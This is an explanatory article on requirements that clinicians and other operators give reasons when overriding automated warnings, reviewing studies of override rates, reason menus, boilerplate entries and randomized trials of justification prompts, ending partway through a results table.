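# Override justification requirements: what stated reasons show about disagreement between people and automation

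## What an override is and what a demand for reasons adds

Many automated systems warn people about what they are about to do, or advise them to do something else, but let them make the final decision. Some also have a justification requirement, which means that anyone who goes against the warning or advice must give a reason. Researchers have studied these requirements mostly in hospitals, where prescribing software checks new orders against the patient's record, but pilots, plant operators and judges face versions of them too.

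Suppose a patient taking simvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, develops a chest infection, and the doctor orders the antibiotic clarithromycin. Clarithromycin slows the body's removal of simvastatin, and the build-up can break down muscle and damage the kidneys. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, give this pair as an example of an interaction severe enough to justify interrupting the prescriber. An alert opens over the order, showing the two drugs and the danger. The doctor can either cancel the antibiotic or continue and give a reason. The doctor picks "will monitor" from a short menu, and the order goes through.

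The doctor may have had a good plan, such as pausing the simvastatin until the infection clears. But at some of the ten American sites that Wright and colleagues studied, the alert window had no button for stopping a drug the patient was already taking. A doctor with that plan had to override the alert, say they intended to stop the older drug, and then remember to do it. The researchers categorized nearly 12,000 of the two million reasons in their data as "agreement, though alert was overridden".

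An override is a person's decision to act against an automated recommendation, warning or block. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* defines a hospital alert as a message that software generates from a rule, an order, an entry in the record or a predictive model. The industrial counterpart is an interlock, a device that stops a machine or process from running in a dangerous state, such as the switch that cuts power to a press when someone opens the guard. People override an interlock by disabling it, which engineers call a bypass. An override log records each override with the time, the person, the case and any reason given. The override rate is the share of warnings or recommendations that people override.

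Logs can also miss overrides. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, compared alerts with patients' charts in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. They sampled 200 alerts logged as overridden and 182 logged as accepted. Many doctors who had "accepted" an alert had deleted the order and then entered the same prescription again. When the team counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override, the number of overrides rose from 200 to 355 of the 382 alerts.

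### Four outcomes and two errors

The automation can be right or wrong about the case, and the person can accept or override it, which gives four outcomes. Park and colleagues had a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judge each of the 382 alerts, and the table shows their counts. In six further cases the reviewers could not decide whether the doctor had responded well.

| | Person accepts | Person overrides |
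|---|---|---|
| **Automation right** | Successful warning: 13 | Inappropriate override: 15 |
| **Automation wrong** | Wrong warning followed: 8 | Appropriate override: 340 |

Doctors overrode 93% of the alerts in this sample, and 340 of the 355 overrides were right for the patient, because the alerts came from fixed rules that took little account of the patient's condition. Only 28 alerts deserved attention (top row), and doctors overrode 15 of them. These figures don't describe the whole hospital, because the team deliberately drew its sample from twenty medications whose alerts doctors often overrode. The reviewers also agreed with one another only moderately about the alerts, and less about the doctors' decisions.

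A person can err by overruling a machine that is right or by following one that is wrong. The tendency to follow a wrong machine when available evidence shows the mistake is known as automation bias. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested for it with 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Each student worked through nine short cases on a simulated prescribing system, and each case included one dangerous prescription. The alerts were correct in some cases and absent in others, and in the rest the software missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one. The students knew that the alerts were occasionally wrong, and they could open a standard drug reference directly from the alert window.

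They dropped the safe drug in 64% of the cases with a false alert, compared with 7% of the cases with no software checking. They overrode correct alerts in only 8% of cases. They also missed the dangerous drug in 78% of cases when faulty software was running, compared with 49% when there was no software. The table has no cell for this mistake, because there is nothing to override when the software gives no alert.

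The students behaved very differently from the emergency doctors in Seoul, who followed 8 wrong alerts out of 354, probably in part because the two groups had learned to expect different things. The students were meeting a new tool whose makers had described it as highly accurate. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, suggests that professional experience alone is not enough protection against wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next forty were wrong, and on those the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, while the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

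A justification requirement usually applies only to overrides, so a doctor who follows a wrong alert doesn't have to explain why. Lyell and colleagues' system also required a reason for overriding an alert but not for removing the drug. They did not test a version without this requirement, so we can't tell how much of the 64% was due to it. Any extra effort required to override applies to good overrides as well as bad ones, and where most warnings are wrong, it applies mainly to good ones. The log also records reasons only for disagreeing with the machine, not for agreeing with it.

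### How often clinicians override

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. Newer reviews of drug-interaction alerts report rates in the upper part of that range. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 articles and found a rate of 90%. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, found a rate of 79.8% across 44 studies, with single studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. In the 2024 analysis, the share of variation between studies that chance cannot explain rounds to 100%, so the pooled average is a poor guide to the rate at any one hospital.

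Wright and colleagues report the largest single count here, 3.1 million interaction alerts during 2016. Clinicians overrode 91% of them, with rates at individual sites ranging from 65% to 95%.

Some override rates are low. In the Saudi data used in *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, physicians overrode 22% of alerts in the emergency room and 29% in outpatient clinics. Narrow, patient-specific alerts can also have lower override rates than average. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers that appear only for patients whose genes make them slow to clear the drugs. Clinicians overrode 37% of these warnings, but the rate varied widely by specialty. Emergency clinicians overrode 3 of 75 and rheumatologists 64 of 112, so the software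 alone is unlikely to explain either rate.

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue. People who receive too many warnings, or too many irrelevant ones, stop paying attention and dismiss the important ones along with the rest. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes the end state as a kind of automatism, in which overriding has become a habit. The idea is plausible, but researchers have measured it badly. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of when fatigue is present. Most reviews only counted alerts or overrides.

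A high override rate does not by itself show alert fatigue, because a doctor who dismisses 340 useless warnings may be paying full attention. Ray and colleagues suggest looking at how responses vary by type of alert. If doctors override every type at about the same high rate, fatigue is a plausible cause. If they mostly misjudge one type, the problem may be how that alert presents the danger, and cutting the number of alerts would not help much. They propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from a recorded starting level.

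Hospitals are also slow to remove bad alerts. Staff interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* admitted that their system had too many interruptive alerts, yet they changed or retired few. Their organisation counted an alert as a success if it fired as designed and gave accurate information, whether or not anyone accepted it.

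### From a passive notice to a hard stop

Designers can make an override easy or nearly impossible. The simvastatin order could meet any of five gates, from weakest to strongest:

1. **Passive notice.** A line of text appears beside the order, and the doctor can carry on without touching it. The alerts in Seoul were of this kind.
2. **Soft stop.** A window interrupts the doctor, who closes it with a click.
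3. **Soft stop with a reason.** The doctor has to pick a coded reason from a fixed menu, or type a free-text reason, before the order can proceed.
4. **Second person's approval.** The order waits until a pharmacist or a specialist agrees to it.
5. **Hard stop.** The software will not accept the combination at all, and the doctor has to choose another treatment.

The second and third gates are not clearly distinct in practice. Only two of the ten sites in Wright and colleagues' data required a reason for every override. At the other eight, giving a reason was optional, and clinicians did so for 8% to 82% of their overrides.

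Writers also use the labels differently. In *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, Powers, Shiffman and colleagues use "hard stop" for both of the last two gates, where the user either cannot proceed or needs a third party's permission. Bresnick's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* quotes their definition of a soft stop, which the user passes by entering a reason. But in *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, a hard stop is any alert that the prescriber must respond to before moving on. The same reason box is therefore a soft stop in one paper and a hard stop in the other. It is clearer to keep "hard stop" for a block that the user cannot pass alone.

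The harder an alert is to override, the more often doctors comply, almost by definition. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a set of hospital figures, puts acceptance of the most severe interaction alerts at 100% with a hard stop and 34% without one. The 100% doesn't reflect the doctors' judgement, since they had no alternative. It also doesn't show what happened to patients for whom the blocked combination was the right choice. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* describes a case in which an alert close to a hard stop caused clinically important delays in treatment. Requiring a reason is an attempt at a middle course that leaves the decision with the doctor but makes overriding the alert take more effort.

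### When the reason comes, and what it is for

The alert on the doctor's screen is a prompt, which means the doctor must give a reason at the moment of the override. Outside medicine, people also commonly give reasons before or after an override. A maintenance crew that wants to bypass an interlock may need a permit, so it must first justify the bypass to someone who can refuse. A cockpit collision-avoidance system gives a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend, when another aircraft is too close. A pilot who departs from that instruction has seconds to act and explains the decision in a report afterwards.

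When a reason is given affects how useful it is as evidence. An applicant for a permit writes before the risk is taken and has a motive to understate it. Someone answering a prompt has usually already made up their mind and wants to get back to work. Someone writing a report afterward has time to think, but knowing the outcome makes it hard to reconstruct accurately how uncertain things seemed at the time.

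Besides prompting prescribers, hospitals sometimes review overrides afterward. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions, and pharmacists then reviewed overrides. The pharmacists recommended a change in 3.2% of the cases they reviewed, and prescribers accepted about four in five of those recommendations.

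Wright and colleagues remark that little has been written about why organisations ask for override reasons, and they list the common answers. Having to justify an override might influence what prescribers do. A record that the prescriber knew of the danger may matter later if the patient is harmed or someone alleges malpractice, and it can save the pharmacist a phone call. The accumulated reasons might also show which alerts need repair. These answers fall under three purposes: changing the decision, assigning responsibility, and collecting data.

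One form rarely serves all three purposes. To change a decision, the form has to appear before the doctor is committed and take enough effort to make them think again. That effort spoils the data, because busy people enter whatever gets them past the screen. A few quick options that fit the alert would produce better data. They should include "this alert is wrong", and doctors should be able to choose it without fear of consequences. It is hard to protect them if the same entry may be used in a malpractice case, where a doctor is better off having entered a phrase that sounds careful, whatever the real reason was.

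To establish responsibility, an override record must name a person and be visible to the people who act next. In hospital systems, other staff often cannot see override reasons, and the reasons rarely reach outpatient pharmacies. One of the ten sites in Wright and colleagues' study offered "defer to pharmacist" as a reason for continuing with an order, but choosing it did not necessarily send the question to a pharmacist.

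## What people write when a reason is required

In the simvastatin example, the doctor picked "will monitor" from a menu written long before the patient fell ill. The database stored that phrase with the doctor's name and the time, but nothing else about the doctor's reasoning, so the value of the record depends heavily on how the form was designed.

Wright and colleagues counted 177 distinct coded override reasons across the menus at ten American sites. Some sites offered three options, while one offered 100. Seven sites included options that had nothing to do with drug interactions, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant" and "Barrett's esophagus", a disease of the gullet. Many sites used one list for every kind of medication alert, in some cases because their software did not allow separate lists. Of the 177 reasons, 89 were irrelevant to the alerts they appeared under, but prescribers still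 chose them 84,911 times.

A long list of reasons encourages people to pick whichever is quickest, and Wright and colleagues suspect that many users pick the top item or a random one. A default option makes this easier. Physicians at the Alabama hospital in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* told the researchers informally that they could often anticipate false alarms and would select a meaningless reason, such as the default. The log entry is the same whether a doctor chose the default or merely left it in place.

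A free-text box lets people give reasons that a menu doesn't list, but its designers have to decide what counts as an answer. Wright and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people often typed a space or random characters to get past a compulsory box. A minimum length would block a single space but not a longer string of random letters. Free text is also hard to share. Wright and colleagues left it out of their data partly because typed reasons in their earlier work had often contained confidential patient information, and sometimes passwords.

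A stored reason may go into a log that only analysts open, or it may appear in the patient's record, where colleagues can see it. Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015) note in *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts* that pharmacists who review orders often find the reasons ambiguous. They had 20 prescribers try two versions of a simulated ordering system, one with a free-text box and one with a menu and a revised layout. The number of clinically appropriate reasons rose by a median of three with the second version. These reasons help the pharmacist, but the researchers wrote the menu themselves, so the improvement doesn't show that prescribers thought harder about the prescription.

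Hospitals have no standard list of override reasons. Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, gathered 150 reasons from six health systems and software suppliers, and more from 30 articles. Each system seemed to have its own wording. They sorted the reasons into six domains: the advice does not apply to the patient, it comes at a bad moment, the evidence behind it is weak, it may lead to a worse outcome, the patient does not want it, or it is impractical. They left "patient refuses" out of the main scheme because, although common, it does not explain why the patient refused. They also found some reasons hard to interpret without context.

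### What the reasons claim

Wright and colleagues sorted their 177 reasons into twelve categories. Three categories, "will monitor or take precautions", "not clinically significant" and "benefit outweighs risk", accounted for 78% of the two million recorded reasons. Grouping the twelve categories by what their reasons assert makes it easier to see which ones an outsider could check.

| What the reason asserts | Categories included | Times chosen | Share |
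|---|---|---|---|
| The prescriber has acted or will act | Will monitor or take precautions; dose adjusted; agreement, though alert was overridden | 909,552 | 45% |
| Something about the patient | Benefit outweighs risk; patient tolerated previously; order is urgent | 488,877 | 24% |
| The alert is wrong | Not clinically significant; error in data | 414,623 | 21% |
| Someone else is responsible | Alert is not the recipient's responsibility | 52,886 | 3% |
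| None of these | Not related to drug interactions; not ordering a medication; see comments | 144,868 | 7% |

A promise to monitor concerns the future, so nobody can check it when the doctor makes it. Some phrases in that first group don't promise anything. "Interaction noted", for example, only acknowledges that the alert appeared.

Some claims about the patient are easier to check than others. Past prescriptions may show whether a patient has taken two drugs together before, but "benefit outweighs risk" is much harder to test. Any doctor who overrides the alert presumably believes it, so the phrase adds little information. A claim that the alert is wrong is mainly useful to the people who maintain the software. Someone who defers to another decision gives no opinion on the danger. They may be entering an order for a drug that a transplant team specified or a treatment plan required.

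These shares don't describe American prescribers in general, because one site, which required a reason and offered a 16-item menu, supplied 1.34 million of the two million reasons. Only five of the ten sites had any option in the "will monitor" category, so prescribers at the other five couldn't choose the most common answer in the study.

### A menu with no reasons on it

The largest collection of stated reasons comes from two hospitals in Riyadh that share an ordering system. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers every medication alert there between June 2015 and December 2017. Physicians overrode 4.23 million of them, or 95.2%. To proceed, they had to choose an entry from a drop-down menu, and were then invited to type a reason as well.

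| Recorded reason | Times recorded | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approved override | 1,835,154 | 43.4% |
| No overridden reason selected | 1,594,313 | 37.7% |
| Physician reviewed drug interaction | 329,606 | 7.8% |
| Physician clinical judgement | 231,177 | 5.5% |
| Physician addressed | 125,788 | 3.0% |
| Physician previously reviewed | 32,648 | 0.8% |
| Other | 32,141 | 0.8% |
| Pharmacist clinical judgement | 19,077 | 0.5% |
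| Consulted physician, OK received | 14,389 | 0.3% |
| Free text | 13,461 | 0.3% |
| Pharmacist reviewed interaction or allergy | 3,989 | 0.1% |

"Physician approved override" only repeats what the log already shows, that a physician saw the alert and went ahead. It doesn't show whether the override was careful or reckless. The hospitals required a reason, but one of the options was "no overridden reason selected". Together, these two entries make up 81% of the record.

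The menu is partly to blame for this. Apart from "other", every real option names who looked at the alert or who made the decision, and none states a fact about the patient or a fault in the alert. About 80% of the alerts warned of duplicate drugs, and some of these were artefacts of ordinary prescribing. A physician who wants a patient to take nine milligrams of warfarin has to combine tablets of different strengths, and each addition can set off another duplicate alert. The physician overrides the alert because the tablets make up a single dose, but can record that reason only by typing it.

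Even the more specific entries are unreliable. Physicians chose "physician reviewed drug interaction" 329,606 times, but they overrode only 310,096 drug-interaction alerts. They therefore gave this reason at least 19,510 times for alerts about something else.

Physicians typed a reason in about one override in 300. Of the 13,461 typed entries, 68% were meaningless, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Many of the others again named an authority, as in "allowed by doctor" or "DR DECISOON". A few explained the case. In one, the physician wrote that a patient was struggling with refills due on different days and so had received all the prescriptions together.

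In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) analysed 6,551 overrides from 2020 at a hospital in Medina. Physicians said they would monitor the patient in 33% of them, that they would adjust the dose in 27%, and that the patient had already tolerated the combination in 26%. They selected no reason in 13%. These three most common reasons don't appear in the Riyadh record, and "physician approved override" doesn't appear in Medina's. The simplest explanation is that the hospitals offered different menus of reasons. If so, the difference doesn't show that Medina's doctors were more inclined to plan for their patients, or Riyadh's to rely on their authority. The Medina figures also cover only interaction alerts, and the researchers grouped the reasons into themes before counting them.

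### Did the promised monitoring happen?

Poly and colleagues list "will monitor" among the most common reasons for overriding both allergy alerts and interaction alerts. It is an attractive answer because the clinician can acknowledge the danger and still place the order.

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, looked for evidence that doctors did what they said they would when they overrode alerts. They studied 36 primary care practices attached to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where experts had already removed many of the less useful alerts. The team randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, 496 in all. Prescribers had to choose one of five coded reasons. The most common was "will monitor as recommended" (44%), followed by "other" (20%), "will adjust dose as recommended" (17%) and "patient has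 already tolerated combination" (16%).

The team set aside 158 overrides that they considered inappropriate because of the risk to the patient, and checked the medical records for the other 338. They counted a promise to monitor as kept if someone had ordered the relevant test within a fixed period, such as three weeks for a clotting test in a patient on warfarin. Prescribers had kept 43 of 121 such promises (36%) and had made 21 of 35 promised dose adjustments. The records supported claims of past tolerance more often. In 63 of 78 cases, the patient had been on the newer drug long enough for its level in the body to settle.

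The 36% comes from the heaviest overriders, so the average prescriber may follow through more often. It also doesn't show that those who didn't follow through were insincere. A doctor can mean to order a test and then forget, particularly when the software records the promise without creating a reminder. The Harvard system let prescribers order follow-up tests as they overrode the alert. Of the ten sites that Wright and colleagues studied, only one had alerts that let a doctor order the promised precaution, and only for a few interactions.

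Promises were also the most common reasons in a more recent study. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, examined an alert that recommended blood-pressure treatment for patients with chronic kidney disease. It appeared 1,243 times during a trial in 15 primary care clinics, and doctors overrode it 742 times. To explain an override, they could either choose "other" or promise to repeat the blood-pressure reading, review the chart, talk to the patient or order a different dose. They chose a promise in 661 of the overrides, or 89%.

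Many of these promises were probably reasonable, because the alert appeared when the doctor opened the chart, often before the doctor had a chance to talk to the patient. Doctors who received the alerts also prescribed or ordered what the guideline recommended more often than doctors who didn't receive them (49.9% against 34.6%). They did much of this outside the alert window, so some action did follow later, although the figures don't connect it to individual promises. Doctors could also click "remind me next visit" without giving a reason. They did this 182 times, and in 18 of those cases they put the alert off again at the following visit. Samal and colleagues think doctors may have used the button partly to avoid giving a justification.

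The same doctors typed 98 comments, and many were far more informative than the menu options. "Angioedema to ACE!" meant that the recommended class of drug had caused the patient dangerous swelling. Others wrote "home BP excellent", "Does not have CKD" and "Not PCP", meaning they were not the patient's regular doctor. One wrote only "x". Another asked in capitals for the removal of an alert "THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT".

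A stated reason is easier to check when it describes a present fact than when it promises future action. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a Belgian hospital where prescribers who overrode an alert about a very severe interaction had to type a reason and confirm it with their password. Pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of these reasons. More than half, 8,159, concerned patients who appeared to be on two blood thinners at once. The software searched seven days either side of each new order, so it flagged patients who had switched from one drug to the other. Doctors mostly typed "no concurrent therapy". In 88 of the 8,159 cases (1.1%), the pharmacists found that the patient was on both drugs, and the doctors accepted their advice every time.

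They intervened more often over some other combinations. For drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, they made a recommendation in 3.7% of cases, because a heart tracing showed a problem or was missing. For certain statins taken with antibiotics from the same family as clarithromycin, as in the simvastatin example, they made one in 60 of 477 cases (12.6%).

The Belgian doctors' reasons look much more reliable than the Harvard prescribers', but the two teams asked different questions. The Belgian pharmacists were deciding whether a prescription needed to change, so they could leave an override alone if the interaction was harmless, even when the typed reason was poor. The 1.1% is still informative because, for that figure, the pharmacists were checking whether the patient was taking both drugs, which is a plain fact.

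### Short entries and unwritten reasoning

Some hospitals try to get better reasons by telling doctors that colleagues will read them. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* covers 560 of these "accountable justifications", typed by 50 primary care clinicians in Chicago in 2019. The alerts concerned opioids, risky medication in older patients, and tests that guidelines discourage for older patients. If a clinician left the box empty, the software noted in the visit record that no justification was given. Even so, clinicians typed something in only 64% of cases, and the rate ranged from 76% for the opioid alerts to 21% for the testing alerts.

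The average entry had 29 characters, about as long as one that read "has tried 4 other therapies". Clinicians usually named a diagnosis or symptom, gave some context, or mentioned a conversation with the patient. Entries on the same theme could differ greatly in detail. To justify a drug, one clinician wrote only "anxiety", while another explained that breathing problems had increased the patient's anxiety. Some wrote that they had discussed the risks at every visit with the aim of stopping the drug, and others wrote only "discussed".

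Three physicians scored each entry from 1 to 9 for clinical appropriateness. They had to discuss 391 of the 560 entries before agreeing on a category, and they rated 65% of all entries "uncertain", the middle category. Most entries therefore did not show, by themselves, whether the decision-making was appropriate. One entry began with "See office visit notes", but the physicians saw only the typed entries, so they could not tell whether a clinician had given the full argument elsewhere in the visit record.

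A doctor who enters an empty reason may still have reasoned well, and either written the reasoning elsewhere or not written it at all. When Slight and colleagues looked up 80 overrides with the reason "other" and no explanation, they found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of them. In 47, the patient had been prescribed both drugs before. In Riyadh, where 81% of the recorded reasons were empty, two reviewers with access to the records judged 244 of 307 sampled overrides (79%) appropriate. Alsaidan and colleagues spread that sample across ten types of alert, with only 37 duplicate-drug alerts in it, so the 79% can't be applied to all 4.23 million overrides, but the sample does show that doctors often enter useless reasons for sound decisions.

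A reviewer who finds a good reason for an override in the patient's chart has shown that the reason existed, but not that the doctor had it in mind. If most alerts are wrong, a doctor who dismisses every one will often be right, and a reviewer will later find respectable reasons in the charts for many of those dismissals. Reasoning that the doctor didn't write down also doesn't help a pharmacist or software developer who has only the log.

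### Rejecting a model's prediction

A drug-interaction alert is based on a rule, so a doctor can point to the part that doesn't fit the patient. A prediction from a machine-learning system may not give the doctor anything as specific to dispute, and some recent hospital systems have had doctors record only whether they agree.

Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues (2026), in *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, studied a deep-learning model that flags hospital patients at high risk of dying, to prompt a conversation about what care those patients want. Doctors answered 1,830 alerts over four years and disagreed with 15.7%. The researchers knew only whether doctors agreed, so they looked at which patient characteristics were associated with disagreement, and found younger age, milder illness and certain diagnoses, including COVID-19. Doctors may have been weighing each patient's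 prospects or applying a rule of thumb about age, and their responses don't show which.

The researchers also tested whether the doctors' answers helped to predict death within 30 days. Their measure was the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived, where 0.5 is chance. Counting a patient as high-risk only if the doctor agreed with the model scored about 0.55 to 0.57. Ignoring the doctor and raising the model's cut-off from 25% to 50% scored in the same range. The test was hard because the model had already selected all these patients as high-risk. Doctors who agreed were much more likely to record a conversation about care, so "agree" may sometimes have meant "I will act on this" as well as "the prediction is right".

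When a log records only "disagree", reading the charts can recover some of the missing reasons. In *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*, a randomized trial from 2025, researchers emailed cancer doctors when a model predicted that a patient would soon change treatment. The doctors disagreed in 44 of their 254 responses. On review, 27 of the disagreements seemed to come from scans that were ambiguous or showed slow or mixed change, and three from patients being too ill to start a new treatment. Only one was a clear false positive by the model, and five had no obvious explanation.

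Very few people give feedback when they don't have to. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) examines a language-model system built into the health records of an academic medical centre, where only 1.6% of users gave explicit feedback. The researchers trained a second model to predict which answers users would reject. Adding the user's profession, the department and the language model in use improved its predictions by 16.3% compared with using the question's text alone. Rejection therefore depended partly on who was asking and where, as well as on the question itself.

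*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes logging whether a clinician accepted, modified or rejected a recommendation, and linking each rejection to what the clinician did next for the same patient. Readers could then compare that action with the stated reason, though it wouldn't reveal why the clinician disagreed.

### Testing for boilerplate

Boilerplate is a stated reason that would be the same whatever the case. If R is the reason and C is the case (the patient and the alert), an entry is pure boilerplate when P(R | C) = P(R), so reading the reason reveals nothing about the case.

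The easiest way to check stated reasons is to tabulate them against types of alert. At the Alabama hospital in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, the most common reason for overriding an allergy alert in 2023 was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", at 42.8%, even though an allergy is not an interaction. The hospital was one of the ten that supplied Wright and colleagues with data from 2016, and the phrase was already on their list. Hospitals can draw up the same table for each doctor to find those who give the same reason for every override.

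A reason can be repeated often and still be informative, however. Belgian doctors repeatedly typed "no concurrent therapy" because the software kept making the same mistake. A better test is to compare how often doctors give a reason when the records show it is true with how often they give it when the records show it is false. If the rates are the same, the reason carries no information. Checking the records can also reveal a missing reason. In Alabama, 70% of the allergy alerts concerned patients who had already received the drug, yet none of the nine most common reasons mentions this.

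Some reasons, such as "Physician approved override" and "clinical judgement", can't be checked against a patient's chart because no finding could make them false. A reviewer can test how specific a typed reason is by attaching it to a different patient's alert and asking a clinician whether anything looks wrong. "Migraine unresponsive to triptans", an entry from Chicago, would look odd on most other patients' records, but "Benefits outweigh risk" would fit nearly all of them.

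Researchers can also test menus by randomizing the order of the options. If the top option always gets the most clicks, whichever reason it is, people are choosing it based on its position on the screen rather than their actual reason.

A doctor who overrides an alert and chooses "will monitor" as the reason is promising to order a test. To find out whether that promise predicts what doctors do, researchers need to check whether those who make it order the test more often than those who override the same alert for a different reason. Slight and colleagues found that 36% of the promised monitoring took place, but they did not report how often prescribers who had not promised monitoring ordered the same tests.

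## Does having to give a reason change the decision?

A doctor who picks "will monitor" without meaning it adds nothing useful to the log, but having to give a reason may lead another doctor to reconsider and cancel the clarithromycin. Researchers can't tell from an override log how often that happens. They have to compare people who must give a reason with similar people who don't, ideally assigned to the two groups at random.

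The results of such trials range from no effect to a fourfold rise in compliance. The size of the effect depends largely on how hard the alert was to get past and what the control group saw instead.

### Two alerts about warfarin

Warfarin prevents blood clots but makes bleeding more likely, and anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen increase that risk. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested two alerts warning hospital prescribers about the combination. The researchers randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to either a custom alert that required a response or the passive alert that came with the ordering system. They counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug that had triggered it.

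That happened after 114 of 464 custom alerts (25%) and 154 of 560 passive ones (28%), so the alert that required a response did slightly worse. The adjusted odds ratio for inappropriate ordering was 1.22, where 1 means no difference and higher values favour the passive alert. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.69 to 2.16. The result is therefore compatible with a modest benefit but doesn't suggest one. The trial is also better evidence about compulsory responses in general than about written reasons, since people can respond to an alert without explaining themselves.

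Strom also led a trial of a much stronger alert, with 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. The alert was for orders combining warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that also increases the risk of bleeding. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, prescribers saw a message that the system could not process the order because of a significant potential interaction. To proceed, they had to either phone the pharmacist or enter one particular reason, that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems. Penn Medicine, the university health system where Strom worked, calls this a "nearly hard stop" and says the team made it inconvenient on purpose. In the control group, pharmacists phoned prescribers who had ordered both drugs, which was the hospitals' usual practice.

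Clinicians did not reorder within ten minutes after 111 of 194 nearly hard-stop alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 alerts in the control group (13.5%). The adjusted odds ratio for reordering was 0.12 (interval 0.045 to 0.33), so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The hospitals' ethics board ended the trial after six months because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients, two of whom needed the antibiotic and two warfarin. Penn Medicine reports that none of them came to harm, although Strom told HealthExec that the intervention had caused harm. The board had originally objected to the trial because it thought the alert would so obviously work that it might be unethical to leave the control group without it.

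At the control group's rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders, so the alert stopped roughly 85 more. Those 85 include both wise and unwise cancellations, so they can't all be counted as benefits when weighed against the four known delays. Penn Medicine notes that about 300 patients a year at these hospitals receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

The second trial shows that an alert can change what doctors order, but most of the pressure on them came from the block. The software accepted only one reason, and doctors with a different reason needed a pharmacist's help.

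### Antibiotics and the visible reason

In the best-known trial of justification requirements, doctors still made the decision, but their colleagues could read the reasons they gave. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) studied 248 clinicians in 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*. They wanted to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for colds, bronchitis and influenza, which antibiotics rarely help.

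The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013), describes the prompt. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses, an alert summarised the guideline against it. Clinicians who still wanted to prescribe were asked to "check the box and write your reason for doing so", with no menu of ready-made reasons. The alert warned that the text would go into the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it. If the box stayed empty, the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". Clinicians who cancelled the order didn't have to write anything.

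The team tested two other interventions alongside the prompt. "Suggested alternatives" listed other treatments, such as non-antibiotic medicines for the symptoms. "Peer comparison" was a regular email showing clinicians whether they were among the 10% with the lowest rates of inappropriate prescribing. The team randomly assigned whole practices to receive none, one, two or all three interventions for 18 months. All the clinicians, including the control group, took a short online course on the guidelines, and the team paid practices or clinicians for taking part.

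| Intervention | Inappropriate prescribing at start | At month 18 | Change in percentage points | Difference from control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 24.1% | 13.1% | −11.0 | |
| Visible justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −18.1 | −7.0 (−9.1 to −2.9) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | −16.3 | −5.2 (−6.9 to −1.6) |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −16.0 | −5.0 (−7.8 to 0.1) |

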